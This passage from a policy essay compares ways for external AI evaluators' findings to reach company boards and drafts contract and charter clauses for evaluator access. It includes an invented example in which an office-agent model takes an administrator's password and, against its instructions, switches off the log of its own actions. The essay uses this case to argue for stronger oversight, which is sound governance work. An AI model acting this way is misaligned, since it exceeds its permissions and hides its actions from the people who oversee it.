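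Anthropic used its redaction right on the wider assessment behind that review. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI in research. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the public report omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. The finding bears on when Anthropic must have its promised protections against theft in place, so it is a matter for the board. A director who read only the public report would have to trust METR's estimate without seeing most of the evidence, which managers could read.

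OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman pledged. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The quoted terms give Apollo no route to the safety committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks earlier, had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

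### Four designs

These proposals, together with existing practice, suggest four ways for a finding to travel.

- Copy to the board. The evaluator reports to management, and management sends the directors a copy. Anthropic's policy, as described secondhand, works roughly like this for risk reports.
- Internal audit. The evaluator reports to the head of internal audit, who reports to the board.
- Hiring committee. The evaluator reports to a committee of independent directors, which also hires it, as an audit committee hires a financial auditor. The fourth layer of the White House accord has such a committee receive reports but does not say that it does the hiring.
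- Publication. The evaluator publishes its report and the company cannot veto it, as at Anthropic with METR.

An invented finding shows how the proposals differ. A company plans to release a model on Thursday 15 April 2027. On Monday 5 April an evaluator finishes 200 runs of a test in which the model works as an office agent. In 12 of them the agent finds an administrator's password and, against its instructions, uses it to switch off the log of its own actions. The evaluator writes: "In 12 of 200 runs the agent switched off its own log against instructions. We do not know why, and we advise against release until the company does."

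Twelve in 200 is 6%. If the runs are independent, the true rate on this test probably lies between 3% and 10%. The company's safety staff repeat the test 20 times and see nothing wrong. That would happen 29% of the time even if the true rate were 6%, but none of them works this out.

| Design | Before the release | What directors read | What they know on 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to the board | 5 April: the report goes to the head of safety. 7 April: her staff repeat the test. 12 April: managers send out the board papers | "External testing found an intermittent logging issue, which we could not reproduce. Appendix 9 has the full report." | There was a logging problem, probably minor. Anyone who opened appendix 9 knows more |
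| Internal audit | 5 April: the report goes to the head of internal audit. 6 April: she asks the safety staff for their account. 9 April: she writes to the committee's chair | "An evaluator saw the agent switch off its log in 12 of 200 runs. Safety staff saw this in none of 20. We have not had time to check either result." | Both figures, and that the two sides disagree |
| Hiring committee | 5 April: the committee's chair and the head of safety get the report together. 7 April: the committee meets the evaluator alone, then the safety staff. 12 April: the evaluator tests a repair | The evaluator's three sentences, then: "After the repair, 2 of 300 runs. We still do not know the cause." | The finding, how well the repair works and what remains unexplained |
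| Publication | 5 April: managers get a draft and have ten working days to ask for redactions | Nothing until 26 April, then the three sentences, without the details of how the agent got the password | Nothing, unless a manager told them |

In the first row, the staff could not reproduce the problem and they attached the report, so no manager lied. But calling the problem "intermittent" and putting the report in an appendix did the most to weaken the finding. The company could easily improve this design by letting the evaluator send the copy itself, on the same day and with its own covering note.

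The head of internal audit gives a fairer account because she has no launch to defend. But she can't resolve the disagreement in four days, and if nobody in her department understands the statistics, she may present 12 of 200 and 0 of 20 as if they cancelled out. This design also works only if the company has an internal audit department that directors listen to.

The committee has the best information, and it must decide whether to launch. After the repair the measured rate is below 1%, but the true rate could still be above 2%. Directors could reasonably postpone the launch, release the model to a few customers, or go ahead. The design is demanding because directors have to be free at two days' notice and the evaluator has to have time for 300 more runs. Its main advantage over the other three designs may come when the contract is up for renewal. In those designs, the managers who read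 "We advise against release" could be the people who choose next year's evaluator.

Publication does badly in the table because it comes late. Real delays can be even longer; METR's November review, for example, judged models as they stood on 15 July. But a manager who knows on 5 April that the three sentences will appear on 26 April has a strong reason to tell the directors first. Publication is also the only design that still works if the committee reads the finding and ignores it. A company could sensibly combine the last two designs, so that the committee hears before the launch and the public some weeks later.

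### Clauses for the contract and the charter

Some of the necessary rules would go in the evaluator's contract. Others belong in the committee's charter, the document in which the board sets out the committee's duties and powers. The following draft borrows from the rules for financial auditors and from the proposals above.

In the contract:

1. The Evaluator shall send every report, complete and unredacted, to the Chair of the Safety Committee at the same time as it sends the report to management.
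2. If the Evaluator thinks a finding could change a decision to release or use a model, it shall tell the Chair within one business day, even if its work is unfinished. It shall state how many tests it ran and what it does not know.
3. The Evaluator shall meet the Committee without managers present every quarter, and before the release of any model it has tested.
4. The Company's right to redact applies only to publication.
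5. The Company shall not end this contract or reduce the Evaluator's access without the Committee's written consent. The Evaluator shall tell the Committee of any information that the Company refuses to provide, and the reason it gives.
6. If the Committee has not answered a finding under clause 2 within five business days, the Evaluator may write to the full board and to the government body named in this contract.

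In the charter:

7. The Committee shall choose the Evaluator and approve its scope and any payment.
8. The Company shall not release a model while a finding under clause 2 is open, unless the Committee approves the release and records its reasons.
9. A finding closes when the Evaluator or internal audit has tested the repair.

Clause 2 lets the evaluator decide what counts as serious, a decision that Charnock and colleagues leave open. An evaluator might use this power too often, but a needless alarm would only require the committee to meet once and answer within a week. Under Clause 1, directors would still receive the minor findings but would not have to act on them. The Federal Reserve wanted a similar arrangement for bank boards in 2017.

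Clause 4 could not override classification, and a company's lawyers would want an exception for privileged documents if any committee member is not a company director. Clause 8 would be the hardest to get accepted outside OpenAI, whose committee can already stop a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg would in practice have to accept it.

### What a direct line would gain

The managers responsible for the launch would no longer control the wording. They could still argue their case, because clause 1 gives them the report at the same time. In the example, the safety staff also meet the committee on the same day as the evaluator.

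The committee would also have a dated text. If the company released the model and the agent later switched off a customer's log, the text would establish what the directors had read on 5 April. Even before anything goes wrong, a director can compare two reports and see that the same finding has returned.

After the 2026 Boeing ruling, if managers were already working on a fix, a Delaware court would probably not treat a disputed result in 6% of test runs as a warning that gave directors a duty to act. A direct line makes it harder for directors to say they didn't know about a problem. Clause 8's requirement that directors approve the release and give reasons would do more to make them act, because the model would stay unreleased if they did nothing.

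### The objections

Few directors could judge whether 12 runs in 200 should alarm them. Paul Christiano is an exception. He co-invented a standard method for training chatbots from human feedback, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, according to the introduction to Christiano's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). There aren't enough people like him for every board, but one such member can question an evaluator on behalf of the rest. A committee without one could hire an adviser, as audit committees do. The decision is only partly technical, so a director who has run a drug company or a bank can ask whether the company should sell a product when nobody knows why it switches off its own log.

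The evidence itself is poor. Cotra (2026), one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. Her point applies equally to the reassuring results that managers present, so it is a reason to show directors the evidence on both sides, with the numbers. The 20 clean runs in the example are weak evidence, because the company would need about 300 to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, which should catch a badly designed test, provided that companies get days and not weeks to respond.

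Directors would also benefit from hearing where experts disagree. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to embed several evaluators and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. Hearing from two evaluators who disagreed would make a committee's discussions harder but give its members a better idea of how much anybody knows.

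Engineers may say less to an evaluator who can contact the committee chair directly. OpenAI already worries about what its staff say. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumour, but it could also keep a true and important remark out of the report. A confidential session with directors is a better place for such a remark. The evaluator could describe the worry without naming the engineer, and the committee could then find out whether it was justified.

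Managers might respond to a direct line by answering questions slowly and literally. Clause 5 covers refusals, and the committee could ask why a promised document took a month to arrive. But the contract can't do much about an evaluator that softens its findings to stay welcome, as METR has admitted doing in small matters. The evaluator would probably soften them less if the committee decided whether to keep it, although the committee might ask the managers' opinion first.

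The objection that boards share management's incentives is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Directors commonly do, and a delayed launch can cost them money. Some will still resist that incentive. Christiano, for example, has said publicly, speaking only for himself, that AI developers should probably slow down now. But a company could as easily fill its committee with people who have never objected to a launch, and a founder who controls the votes can replace those who do. In that case, a direct line would get findings to the board promptly, but the directors would not want to act on them. The remedy has to come from outside the board, through publication or a government body, which is why the draft needs clause 6 and why the evaluator should keep its right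 to publish.

Lawyers will worry that a written finding could reach the other side in a lawsuit. After the Capital One ruling, a cautious general counsel might prefer that evaluators report by phone. That makes less sense if the evaluator is going to publish anyway, because a finding that directors never saw would be much harder to explain to a judge than a written one they answered within a week. The evaluator and the company can also agree in advance what happens if a court demands the documents, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. A worried company might still avoid bad findings by narrowing the evaluator's scope to exclude tests that could produce them. Clause 7 gives the committee the final word on scope, but directors would have to know enough to notice that a test was missing.
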